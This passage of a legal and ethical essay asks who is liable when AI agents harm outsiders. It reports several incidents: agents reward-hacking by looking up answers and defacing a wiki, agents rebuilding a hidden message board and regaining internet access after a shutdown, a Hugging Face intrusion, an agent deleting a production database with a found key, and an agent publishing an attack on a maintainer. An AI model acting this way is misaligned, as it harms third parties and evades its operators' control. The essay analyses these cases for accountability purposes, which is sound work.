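The second premise is true of the exact act, but we rarely require people to foresee exact acts. The quarry company doesn't know which window will crack. Matthias considers this reply in a footnote and rejects it, because a statistical fact about a machine's performance is no guarantee against errors. But a guarantee is too much to ask for. We blame drunk drivers for taking a risk, even though most of them get home safely.

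Statistics also become more informative as runs get larger. Suppose one agent in a thousand will write to an outside site during its task. Someone who launches a single agent can reasonably expect no trouble, but someone who launches 10,000 should expect about ten incidents. If the agents act independently, the chance of having none is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. Agents that copy one another aren't independent, so a run with no incidents could be more likely than that, but the expected number is still ten.

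OpenAI knew about this general kind of behaviour. In its report on Hugging Face, it describes looking up answers online as a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in an unintended way, and traces the problem back at least a decade to an agent that circled in a boat-racing game collecting points instead of finishing. The read-only restriction on the wiki agents also suggests that someone had considered the possibility of unwanted writing. The message board is more likely to have surprised OpenAI. OpenAI believes that agents without a communication tool learned to communicate by generalising from training in which other agents had one, and it reached that view only after investigating the July attack.

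The third premise also fails, because although nobody steered each edit, OpenAI chose the task, the scoring, the tools and the network connection, and it could stop the run. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a lift without advertising its dangers, but says there may have been no safe alternative. OpenAI has since found a safe alternative, which is to train on stored web pages, though it's unclear how practical that would have been in May.

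Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, gives an example of control through access. In April, a coding agent at PocketOS, a small software company, ran into a problem with a password. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's production database and the backups stored nearby. The deletion took about nine seconds. The agent broke the safety rules PocketOS had written for it but never exceeded the access it had. Although PocketOS couldn't have predicted the deletion, it could have kept the key somewhere the agent couldn't get to it.

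Even if all three premises held for the first incident, they would be weaker for the second. OpenAI's security team responded to an outage on 5 July, the company resumed its cybersecurity evaluations, and by 8 July agents had rebuilt their internal message board and regained access to the internet. A team had seen similar activity in late May, but the leaders handling the outage didn't know about the message board. That may excuse those leaders, but it is a weaker excuse for OpenAI as a company, because it decides how its teams share warnings.

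### Hammers and dogs

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, objects to the idea that agents "break loose" with "wills and desires of their own". On 25 September, he said that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool, according to The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable*. In Townhall's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026), he compares an agent to a hammer and wants the man who wielded it to suffer the consequences.

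Ferguson also claimed that audit trails in many of these incidents showed that the agents "were instructed to go do things and they did it". He may have seen records that the public hasn't, but the published evidence doesn't support his claim for DseWiki or Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents had instructions to look up facts or solve security exercises. In one working note from July, an agent described its attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" and carried on.

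Ferguson's conclusion doesn't depend on the claim about instructions, because a company can be responsible for what it sets running without having ordered every step. It is less clear which company he means. As a commissioner in 2024, he opposed punishing Rytr, which made an AI writing tool, merely because customers could use it to produce fake reviews. Brinsa takes the two positions together to mean that direction, knowledge and control matter, and that supplying a capable model isn't enough to make a company responsible. On that reading, the developer is responsible for what happens in its own training runs, but after release the customer usually is.

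Bruce Schneier, a security technologist who lectures at the Harvard Kennedy School, compares agents to dogs in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*. He says that when a dog bites someone, the owner is responsible and can't plead that "the dog went rogue".

A dog is a better comparison than a hammer for an agent that does something nobody ordered, because a hammer does nothing unless someone swings it. A dog acts by itself, and we still hold its owner responsible. The owner chose to keep it, enjoys its company and decides whether to let it off the lead, and the dog can't pay for the damage it does. The same reasons apply to an agent and its operator.

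But a dog usually has one owner, while an agent may have a developer that trained it, a company that built a product around it and a customer who gave it a task. Schneier holds whoever releases the agent accountable. For OpenAI's internal runs that is OpenAI, but once customers use an agent it could mean either the developer or the customer. A developer also bears more responsibility than a dog owner, because it does far more to shape its agent's habits. A dog's instincts predate its owner, whereas OpenAI found that training had reinforced the agents' increasing attempts to probe their surroundings for ways to cheat.

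A developer could also accept the comparison and use it as a defence. Under an old common-law rule, a dog's owner was generally liable for a bite only if they already knew the dog was dangerous. The developer could likewise argue that it isn't liable for the first harm its agents cause, because it didn't yet know they were dangerous. That rule would be generous to a company that can deploy thousands of agents before anyone tells it about the first harm.

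### Developer, evaluator, customer, cloud provider, host

The developer is the obvious party to hold responsible when it also operates the agents, as OpenAI did on DseWiki. OpenAI set the task, stood to benefit from the result and held the records. Its best defence is that it tried to prevent the agents from writing and that the public gains when companies discover dangerous behaviour before release. Companies may look less hard for unexpected behaviour if they are blamed every time they find it.

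This is a good reason to judge an early, honestly reported mistake leniently, but not to make the wiki's moderator bear the burden of the experiment. OpenAI therefore owed the wiki help from the first edit, however much blame the company deserves. It publicly accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face incident on 21 July, and later conceded that some early signals could have prompted a quicker response, as Fortune (2026) reports.

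An outside evaluator can deserve more blame than the developer. In October 2026 Trajectory Labs, an AI testing company, gave agents based on Google's Gemini 4 Argon an impossible task to see whether they would behave as OpenAI's agents had in July. Trajectory Labs often told the agents never to stop or give up, and in some runs it gave them internet access. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, the agents tried to hack the website of the research nonprofit Epoch AI to find test answers that didn't exist, and used false identities to ask its employees for answers. Both organisations say the agents reached no private data.

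Trajectory Labs can't easily call this unforeseeable, because it was testing for this kind of behaviour. In its favour, it ran the tests with the safeguards that Google applies to customers, so the public can learn something from the results about a model already in use. Google also bears some responsibility, since its safeguards didn't prevent the attempts. But Trajectory Labs began the first experiment without Epoch AI's knowledge, when it could have asked first. Epoch AI now wants testers to obtain written consent. A contractor that runs a test the developer designed has a better excuse, provided it had no reason to expect trouble.

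After release, much of the control passes to customers. They choose the task and supply the passwords, so they can often prevent harm by granting less access. OpenAI's developer documentation advises customers to keep their own safeguards, "including human approval for consequential actions". Customers can reply that they can't inspect the model, and that someone who asks an agent to book a table has no reason to expect it to attack the restaurant's website. The model's developer also keeps some control. According to the same documentation, OpenAI monitors some customers' agents and can stop a conversation.

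Often no one party's actions would have caused the harm alone. Brinsa imagines an employee who asks an agent to draft a reply to a complaint. The employer has connected the agent to customer records and outgoing email, and the company that built the application lets the agent send messages without confirmation. If the agent sends out private information, the employee's harmless request explains little of what went wrong. Contracts may settle how the companies divide the costs, but the person whose information leaked is not a party to those contracts.

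Microsoft rented out the machines behind nearly all of the DseWiki edits. A cloud provider earns money from a run, can cut off the machines and, unlike the host, knows which customer is renting an address. But it doesn't know what task the customer has set, and a steady stream of wiki edits is not unusual in a large data centre. Making providers inspect everything their customers do would also invade those customers' privacy. A provider becomes responsible mainly when it receives an abuse report from a host and fails to act or pass the complaint on.

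A developer might also argue that the host shares the fault because it ran old software. DseWiki apparently saved edits that arrived as ordinary page requests, which modern wikis usually refuse, so up-to-date software might have kept the agents out. The Wikidata Query Service also ran on a database program abandoned years earlier. Hosts do have duties to the people who rely on them. For example, a company that stores customers' secrets on a neglected server has let those customers down, no matter who breaks in.

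DseWiki, however, owed OpenAI no protection against OpenAI's own agents. Its old software had served a small community for 25 years, and it caused the posts only in the weak sense that the founders' decision to start a wiki did. Relying on hosts to prevent such harm would also take far more work, because thousands of volunteers would each have to update a website against visitors they had never heard of, whereas OpenAI could restrict its own network connection once. A weakness in a host's site can still reduce what the developer must repair, for example if the host ignores a clear warning and lets the damage continue.

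The 14 exposed credentials that an agent collected at Hugging Face belonged to users of the platform, so the users' carelessness, rather than the host's, may have made the attack easier. The agents also exploited flaws in Hugging Face's own systems, but those flaws were previously unknown, so it's hard to blame the company for not having fixed them.

### When no single agent does noticeable harm

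Most individual posts on DseWiki were trivial, although mobiFlip's *OpenAI reagiert auf „Wiki Incident“ und kündigt neue KI-Regeln an* (2026) mentions nine restorations of the altered front page. The agents' actions should be judged by their total effect, as in Parfit's example of the torturers, and OpenAI is responsible for that effect because it launched all the agents.

The harder case is a swarm with many operators. Suppose that a server can handle 100 requests a second, and that three operators' agents each send 40. Together they send 120, and the server fails. Without any one of the operators, it would have received 80 and kept running, so the failure depended on each of them. If a fourth operator's agents also send 40, the total is 160. Removing any one operator still leaves 120, so each can truthfully claim that the server would have failed anyway.

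The arrival of a fourth operator shouldn't clear the other three of responsibility. The cost of repair should be shared by contribution, so if all contributed equally, three operators would each pay a third and four would each pay a quarter. Blame depends on what each could know. A customer with one agent can't see the other traffic, but a developer whose model drives all four agents may be able to, and could slow them all down. If scrapers and OpenAI's agents together overloaded the query service in May, OpenAI would owe a share of the repair cost even if the service would have failed without its agents.

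### When nobody can find the operator

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) quotes him explaining that the maintainers were struggling with poor machine-written contributions, so they required any new code to involve a human who understands the change. In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small performance improvement. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software for running AI agents (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh rejected the change, and the agent published an article of about 1,100 words attacking him.

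The operator later came forward anonymously. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh relays the operator's account of a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator supervised the agent very little, often replying to its reports with something like "you respond, dont ask me", and claims not to have ordered the article or read it before it was published. The agent ran on a file of instructions that it was a "scientific programming God" and should not back down. It may have written parts of that file itself.

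Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the article without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. These are one victim's estimates, based partly on a statement that nobody can verify, but the operator is responsible in all three cases. Even if the agent acted without direction, the operator gave it a combative personality, or let it acquire one, and chose not to supervise it. The operator then left it running for six days after the article appeared, when the harm had already happened and no longer had to be foreseen.

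Someone is responsible here, but Shambaugh doesn't know who, so this isn't a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense. If nobody were responsible, we might need new rules for assigning blame or spreading the cost. When the operator is merely hidden, the existing rules would be enough if hosts could trace agents to the people who run them.

The companies that supplied the models might also be responsible, but the operator switched between several of them, and none could see everything the agent did. GitHub, where the agent submitted its code, could suspend the account but had no part in writing the article. It would be unfair to hold the suppliers or GitHub fully responsible just because they are easier to find than the operator. A supplier that makes anonymous operation easy can still bear part of the responsibility, because it knows that some operators will disappear when something goes wrong.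 Until someone can identify such operators, most of the harm falls on people like Shambaugh, who asked the operator to shut the agent down and could do little else.

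## Liability in court and the new laws on agents

A host who can't find out whose agents caused the trouble has nobody to sue. DseWiki's owners no longer have that problem, because OpenAI has acknowledged that the agents were its. Leitner, who provides the server, or the person who runs the wiki could bring a claim in Austria, where Leitner lives, or in California, where OpenAI is based. Nobody has reported that either has done so. Under existing law they would probably recover little or nothing, mainly because courts rarely count a volunteer's time as a loss.

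OpenAI couldn't avoid liability by blaming the agents. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, explains that the standard summary of American agency law treats a program as an instrument of whoever uses it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for a wrong answer from its website's chatbot, rejecting its argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. Since 1 January 2026, California law has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in a civil case that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). A company can still argue that it couldn't have foreseen the harm.

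### What DseWiki's owners would have to prove

| Route | What the owner must prove |
|---|---|
| Negligence | OpenAI owed the owner a duty of care, fell short of it, and so caused a kind of loss that courts compensate |
| Trespass to chattels (movable property, here the server) | OpenAI intentionally interfered with the server and so damaged it or impaired its working |
| Strict liability for dangerous activities | OpenAI did something unusual that carries a serious risk of physical harm even when done carefully, and harm of that kind followed |
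| Federal computer-crime law (CFAA) | OpenAI intentionally gained unauthorised access and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year |
| California computer-crime law | OpenAI knowingly accessed or used the computer without permission and caused some damage or loss |
| Product liability | OpenAI supplied a defective product, which injured someone or damaged property |

In a negligence claim, carelessness may be easier to prove than a loss that a court will compensate. OpenAI intended the agents only to read the web, yet they wrote on DseWiki for four weeks before anyone is likely to have stopped them. But American courts usually refuse to compensate a financial loss that doesn't come from an injury or from damage to the claimant's property. After a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of people from their homes, local businesses sued the gas company for lost trade, and California's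 Supreme Court rejected their claims in 2019. An unpaid moderator who deletes pages is in an even weaker position than those businesses, having lost no money. The owners could argue that the agents damaged the wiki itself, for example by altering its front page, but restoring an old version repairs most of that damage.

An Austrian court would normally apply the law of the country where the damage occurred. Austrian and German courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial losses, except when the defendant broke a law meant to protect people like the claimant. Laws against altering someone else's data plausibly qualify, but the claimant would then have to prove the intent those laws require.

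The leading Californian case on trespass to chattels, *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), makes the tort hard to use against unwanted visitors on a server, even though it seems suited to them. Ken Hamidi, a former Intel employee, sent six mass emails criticising the company to as many as 35,000 of its staff. Intel told him to stop and tried to block the emails, but he got around the block. The California Supreme Court ruled four to three that he hadn't committed trespass, because his emails neither damaged Intel's computers nor impaired how they worked. The majority didn't count the time employees spent reading the emails, and said it would be circular to treat the effort of blocking them as damage they had caused.

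DseWiki's owners would face the same problem. The evenings the moderator spent removing unwanted messages are much like the hours Intel's technicians spent, and nobody has reported that the server slowed down. Impairment is therefore the element they would be most likely to fail to prove. Wikimedia would have a better case over the May outage if it could show that OpenAI's agents made a real difference to the load. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a federal court barred a company's program from searching eBay's site, which it had been doing up to 100,000 times a day. The searches were only about 1.5% of the load, but the court was concerned that other companies might follow and together overwhelm the servers.

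Under strict liability, the owners wouldn't have to prove carelessness. Courts apply it to blasting and storing explosives, where a serious risk remains however careful people are. Posts on a wiki involve no risk of physical harm, and that alone would probably defeat the claim. OpenAI's later move to stored web pages would weaken it further, because strict liability doesn't fit an activity if the developer can remove the risk by taking a precaution. The move also helps a negligence claim, as long as the precaution was practical in May.

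The owners would face two obstacles under the federal hacking law, proving intent and meeting the $5,000 loss threshold. Small hosts can't easily meet the threshold by combining their losses, because the statute allows losses from related acts on different computers to be added up only in cases brought by the US government. The law also bars private suits under it for negligent software design, so the owners couldn't use it to claim that OpenAI had designed its agents negligently.

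California's computer-crime law is probably their best route. It sets no minimum loss, covers the reasonable cost of checking whether anyone altered the system, and allows a court to award legal fees. It also treats a person who accesses a computer in another jurisdiction as having accessed it in both places, which helps an owner abroad. The claim is most likely to fail on knowledge, because the law punishes only those who act "knowingly". It would therefore be strongest for the July edits, which were a small part of the total.

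Product liability fails at an earlier step because it applies to companies that sell or distribute products, and OpenAI supplied nothing to anyone when it ran its own agents. If a customer's agent had flooded the wiki, OpenAI would have supplied something, and the question would be whether software counts as a product. A George Mason University presentation on chatbot liability (2026) discusses this question in connection with *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which a mother sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son's suicide and a federal judge in Florida let her product claims go forward. That early ruling concerned a death, however, and product liability has rarely compensated people who lost only time.

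### How much care is worth taking

Courts need a way to decide whether a developer was careless. The best-known formula comes from the American judge Learned Hand, who set it out in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was away. Let *B* be the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of an accident without it, and *L* the loss if the accident happens. Someone who skips the precaution is negligent if *B* < *P* × *L*.

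Suppose, for illustration, that a training run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flooding a given small wiki with posts, and that a flood causes 30 hours of work at 50 euros an hour, or 1,500 euros. The expected loss to that wiki is 1.50 euros. If an engineer needs 200 euros' worth of time to find the wiki and block the agents from it, the precaution costs more than a hundred times what it saves. By Hand's test, the developer isn't careless for skipping it.

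Now suppose that the agents can reach 10,000 such wikis, each with the same small chance of a flood. The developer should expect ten floods and a total loss of 15,000 euros. A network filter that stops agents from writing anywhere costs, say, 10,000 euros. The developer would be careless to go without the filter, although the risk to each wiki hasn't changed. One filter protects every wiki, so it makes sense to weigh its cost against the total expected loss.

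If a precaution works only part of the time, a court should count only the losses it would prevent. If the filter stops six floods in ten, it saves 9,000 euros on the first run, slightly less than it costs. It pays for itself on the second run if the developer can reuse it at no further cost. A stored copy of the web might cost 2 million euros and prevent every flood. It would save 15,000 euros a run and pay for itself after 134 runs.

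Whether a precaution for one wiki is worth its cost can depend on what the developer knows. By the last week of June, OpenAI's staff had seen the posts on DseWiki. If there was a one-in-two chance that agents would return, and a return would take up ten hours of the moderator's time, the expected loss was 250 euros. The 200-euro block would therefore have been worth its cost by then, though it wasn't before the run.

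The test is less useful for making developers pay. When judging carelessness, a court can consider the risk to all 10,000 wikis, but each owner recovers only their own loss. Suppose one in ten owners of flooded wikis traces the agents and wins in court. The developer then pays 1,500 euros on average, far less than the 10,000 euros the filter costs. A company that cared only about lawsuits would skip the filter and occasionally lose a case. The gap could be wider in practice, because a court might not count the moderator's hours as a loss.

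### Two gaps in European law

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, and it expressly counts software as a product. It applies only to products that a company places on the market or puts into service after 9 December 2026, five months after the last known edits on DseWiki. Even a wiki flooded in 2027 might not benefit, because a manufacturer escapes liability if it shows that it did not place the product on the market or put it into service.

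Placing a model on the market means supplying it to others in the EU as part of a business, so a developer that trains an unreleased model hasn't done this. It is less clear whether the developer has put the model into service, which the Directive defines as the first use of a product in the EU, in the course of a commercial activity, when nobody has placed it on the market before. An owner could argue that a training run in a European data centre is such a use. The developer would reply that training is part of making the product, but that reply seems less convincing when the company is using a finished model for its own work. A run on American servers would also raise the question of whether the model was used in the EU. No court has decided these points, but a model that never leaves its developer probably falls outside the Directive.

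For agents that customers use, the Directive could help a small wiki more than a large one. Only natural persons can claim, and they can recover for destroyed or corrupted data that they don't use professionally. An individual who runs a wiki as a hobby could qualify, but the Wikimedia Foundation couldn't. The individual would still have to show a loss. An agent that adds thousands of pages doesn't necessarily destroy any data, and according to the Directive's preamble, there may be nothing to compensate if the owner can restore the data free of charge.

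The second gap is in the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. It defines such testing much more narrowly than the ordinary meaning, which would seem to cover agents on a live wiki. Under the Act, the term means the temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act.

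If OpenAI was training its agents, it wasn't checking their compliance with anything. The run could therefore have taken place in the real world without counting as "testing in real-world conditions", and the exemption would then still cover it. A regulator could answer that lawmakers excluded real-world testing from the exemption because it affects outsiders, and that they can't have meant to let a company avoid the rule by calling its run training. This reading fits the law's purpose better, but the definition of real-world testing makes it difficult to defend.

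Winning that argument would help the wiki less than it seems. The Act's detailed conditions for real-world tests, such as a plan approved by a regulator and a normal limit of six months, apply to high-risk systems like those used in hiring, not to an agent that looks up tobacco statistics. The tester must also obtain consent from the people who take part in the test, but the Act doesn't mention website owners. A company that runs such a test remains liable for the damage under ordinary national law, so DseWiki's owners would have the same claims as before.

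### California and the nonprofits

The public authorities suing OpenAI can avoid some of these difficulties because they don't have to show a loss of their own. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI engaged in unfair competition, which in California includes unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and that it created a public nuisance.

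Bonta alleges that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also disputes OpenAI's statements that it kept its experiments under strict control, citing the company's own account that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. That account would help OpenAI under a hacking law that requires knowledge, but it hurts the company here because California argues that OpenAI should have been watching.

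OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, these are cases the company reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state wants $2,500 from each of the two named defendants for each violation it proves. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total could be much higher if the court counted violations differently, for instance by the number of misleading statements.

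A court order would matter more. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Daniel Ho, who teaches law at Stanford, told KQED's Rachael Myrow that an order could require better monitoring of agents, and that the exchange of evidence before trial could produce a fuller account of what happened (*California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, 2026). The evidence may be the most valuable result for outsiders, especially if it includes the wiki agents' working notes, but the public may never see it if the two sides settle.

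OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, says the suit appears to "single out" the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. He points to the reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports Bonta's claim that OpenAI hasn't answered detailed questions about other incidents. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed his office several times.

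The claim about misleading statements depends on what OpenAI told the public, so it is a weak defence that other laboratories have the same problem. That defence may work better against the claim that OpenAI's testing was unreasonable, since courts consider what others in an industry do. OpenAI can contest the nuisance claim by arguing that its agents intruded on particular organisations, because a public nuisance has to affect a community or a considerable number of people. California will probably rely on the danger to hospitals and power grids, which is a prediction about future attacks. No court has yet ruled on any of these questions.

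A private nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), had sued OpenAI first, filing a suit over the Hugging Face hack in the same court on 29 September. LASST argues that OpenAI broke California's computer-crime law, and it cites the new statute to block the defence that the agents acted on their own. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the group's argument that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents." OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

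LASST doesn't own the servers that the agents entered, so it had to claim an injury of its own. It says that its staff diverted dozens of hours from other work to brief regulators and the public. A 2023 ruling by California's Supreme Court gives this argument some support. The court accepted that a doctors' association had lost money or property, as the unfair-competition law requires, when it diverted paid staff time to counter an insurer's policy. Oddly, this reasoning may cover the hours a nonprofit pays its staff to explain an attack but not the hours a volunteer spends cleaning up after it.

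LASST is seeking a court order rather than damages. According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*, the order would bar OpenAI's agents from other people's systems without permission and make the company change unsafe development practices. The proposed ban covers access that OpenAI causes "knowingly", so it might not have covered the first weeks on DseWiki, when the company may have been unaware of what its agents were doing. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, says the group sued because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, had not.

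On 12 November, several nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and two other companies to freeze the development of advanced AI (Atkins, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*). The suit concerns catastrophes that the companies' own executives have predicted, so it offers little help to the owner of a wiki.

### Florida and the other states

Florida's case began before the public knew about any of the agents, and the original complaint was about ChatGPT and its users. The Florida Attorney General filed the *Complaint* (2026) on 1 June against OpenAI and against its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists negligence, strict liability, public nuisance and deceptive practices among the legal grounds. The state wants up to $10,000 for each deceptive practices violation.

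On 28 September, Florida added a request for a temporary injunction against developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party. According to Dickinson Wright, the state supported the request by alleging that developers were looking into tens of thousands of cases of agents escaping sandboxes, hijacking websites and the like. The injunction would directly affect training runs, but Florida will have to connect them to a case it built around a consumer product. On 9 November, the firm still described the injunction as a request.

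At least eight states had sued OpenAI over its chatbot before California acted, mostly over harm to children and bad medical advice. Those suits don't concern agents on other people's websites. Fifteen states other than California have told OpenAI to preserve its records about Hugging Face, an early step that may not lead to a case. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the experimental model as one that OpenAI had "released", but OpenAI attributes the attack mainly to a model it used only internally. The difference could decide a case, since product liability depends on whether a company supplied the product to anyone.

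### Lawsuits or rules

The White House prefers lawsuits to new rules. According to Stanciuc, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed when creators "are liable for what they build and generate". A rule written in 2026 may not fit the agents of 2028, whereas the threat of paying for damage gives a company a reason to find its own precautions. But liability works only if courts make the company pay for most of the damage it does, and existing law doesn't do that for a wiki whose main loss is volunteers' time.

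The administration has also put informal pressure on companies. After Anthropic disclosed the invented tip to the Philadelphia police, the administration's Super Intelligence Force told AI firms on 9 October to report incidents and repair any harm, and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility". Neither this warning nor the accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September gives a host a claim it could take to court. Senator Richard Blumenthal dismissed the accord as unenforceable, according to Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*.

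The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has confirmed an inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. Such inquiries can take years, and the FTC hasn't accused anyone of breaking the law over these incidents. Under its long-standing policy on unfair practices, a small harm to many people can count as a substantial injury. This policy fits the damage agents do to scattered websites better than most private claims do, although the FTC would have to treat the websites' owners or users as consumers. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first unfair practice, so any action would probably end in an order about future conduct.

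In Congress, the Republican senator Josh Hawley also favours liability but thinks that existing law needs changing. On 1 October he and the Democrat Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would extend the CFAA. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes three main changes:

- An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss.
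- A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.
- The US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to stop operators and developers from committing hacking offences.

The words "had reason to know" in the bill would make the biggest difference. Under present law, as in Britain, a company can benefit from not watching its agents. Under the bill, a developer that had seen its model's results on hacking tests could hardly claim not to know what the model can do. It could still defend itself by showing that its safeguards were reasonable, which courts could judge using something like Hand's test.

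Hawley presents the bill as ordinary product law. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes him saying of agents at a Senate hearing, "At the end of the day, they're a product." His earlier bill with Senator Dick Durbin, the AI LEAD Act, would classify AI systems as products so that people could bring product claims, according to his office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. That would settle the argument over software but might not help against a model that its developer never supplied to anyone. The newer bill is more useful for training runs because it covers the operator, who in training is the developer.

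Either bill would have to pass a Congress in which Hawley is at odds with much of his own party, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected further regulation. Dickinson Wright noted on 9 November that there was still no federal statute on liability for AI agents. Hawley's bill with Murphy would help DseWiki less than Hugging Face, because it concerns hacking and most of the agents' posts went through the same open page that everyone else uses. The agents' attempts to plant code on the wiki are closer to hacking, but the owners would need to show damage or loss from those attempts, and the amount might still have to reach $5,000.

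Representative Lori Trahan has released a draft that would hold developers responsible even if they took reasonable care. Under it, a claimant wouldn't have to prove carelessness, and so wouldn't need Hand's formula or the developer's records. The only obstacle left for DseWiki's owners would be persuading a court that tens of hours of unpaid work are a loss that somebody has to pay for.

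## What contracts and insurance can shift

A contract can put a price on losses that courts rarely compensate, such as an hour of unpaid work. But it generally binds only the people who agree to it, and DseWiki's owners were not party to the contracts behind the agents' run. OpenAI has contracts with its customers, with outside evaluators and with Microsoft, which rents it machines. A host's only contract with a visitor is likely to be its own terms of service, if it has any.

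### What "solely responsible" means for a host

Developers' terms put most of the risk of an agent's actions on the customer. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), customers must supervise their agents and "are responsible for actions they take". ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, dates this clause to 30 September. Customers are also "solely responsible" for what they do through apps that connect ChatGPT to other websites, such as a restaurant's booking page. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make the customer responsible for all activity under its account. National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms* quotes a similar clause that makes businesses "solely responsible" for Meta's AI features, and objects that the customer knows least about how the model behaves. Loyal Agents surveyed the terms of four consumer AI products and found that paying for a subscription made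 little difference to who bore the risk.

A host never agreed to these clauses, so they can't stop it from suing the developer. They only affect how the developer and the customer divide the cost. Suppose a travel agency's agent floods a wiki, and a court holds the agency and the developer jointly liable for 1,500 euros. The host can collect the whole sum from either of them. If the developer pays, it may be able to recover the money from the agency. But if the agency is bankrupt, the developer bears the loss despite the clause.

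The agency would find it much harder to recover money from the developer. Anthropic promises to defend its business customers only against claims about intellectual property. It caps its other liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and excludes indirect losses and lost data. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, the cap for trial versions of a service is $1,000 or those fees, whichever is lower. An agency that had paid $600 could recover at most $600. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI business terms* records a cap of twelve months' fees in OpenAI's agreement too, and Reworked describes such caps as typical of the large providers.

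Customers also agree to protect the developer against some legal claims. OpenAI's May 2025 business agreement required customers to cover its costs if a third party sued over an application they had built. Anthropic's customers must cover its costs for claims about use that violates its usage policy. According to Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), the latest version of that policy also exposes a business to risk from its own users' behaviour.

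It is unclear whether an intrusion that nobody requested counts as the customer's "use" of the model. The travel agency would argue that it asked only for hotel prices. Mayer Brown's *The Risks And Disputes That May Arise In Agentic AI* (2026) predicts that customers will blame developers for a lack of safeguards, and that developers will blame customers for how they used the agent.

These clauses matter to hosts mainly because they affect developers' incentives. A developer can fix a fault in a model once for everybody, but has less reason to do so if customers pay for the accidents. The clauses don't matter in the DseWiki case, because OpenAI ran the agents itself and had no customer to shift the costs to.

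Meta's terms also permit it to crawl pages that a business links to, which could include another person's website. National Law Review notes that Meta might treat the business's agreement as permission to crawl that site, even though its owner never agreed. The business's agreement shouldn't bind the owner, since a business can't consent on behalf of a stranger.

### Evaluators and cloud providers

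Developers rarely publish their contracts with outside evaluators. OpenAI's *Professional services security measures* (2026) sets out how its subcontractors must protect its confidential data. Even if those rules apply to evaluators, protecting OpenAI's data doesn't protect a website that an agent visits during a test.

Cloud contracts are closer to what a host needs. Microsoft's standard terms forbid customers to use its cloud to disrupt other people's systems or access them without authorisation. If OpenAI's contract includes the same rule, Microsoft could have suspended the machines behind the DseWiki edits, but the wiki's moderator had no contractual right to make it do so. The marketplace terms described in the cloud company Vercel's *Updates to legal terms June 2026* (2026) address the excuse that a tool acted alone by counting the actions of third-party tools as the customer's own.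 The customer must also report unauthorised activity, presumably to Vercel rather than to the affected website.

### When a site's terms bind a program

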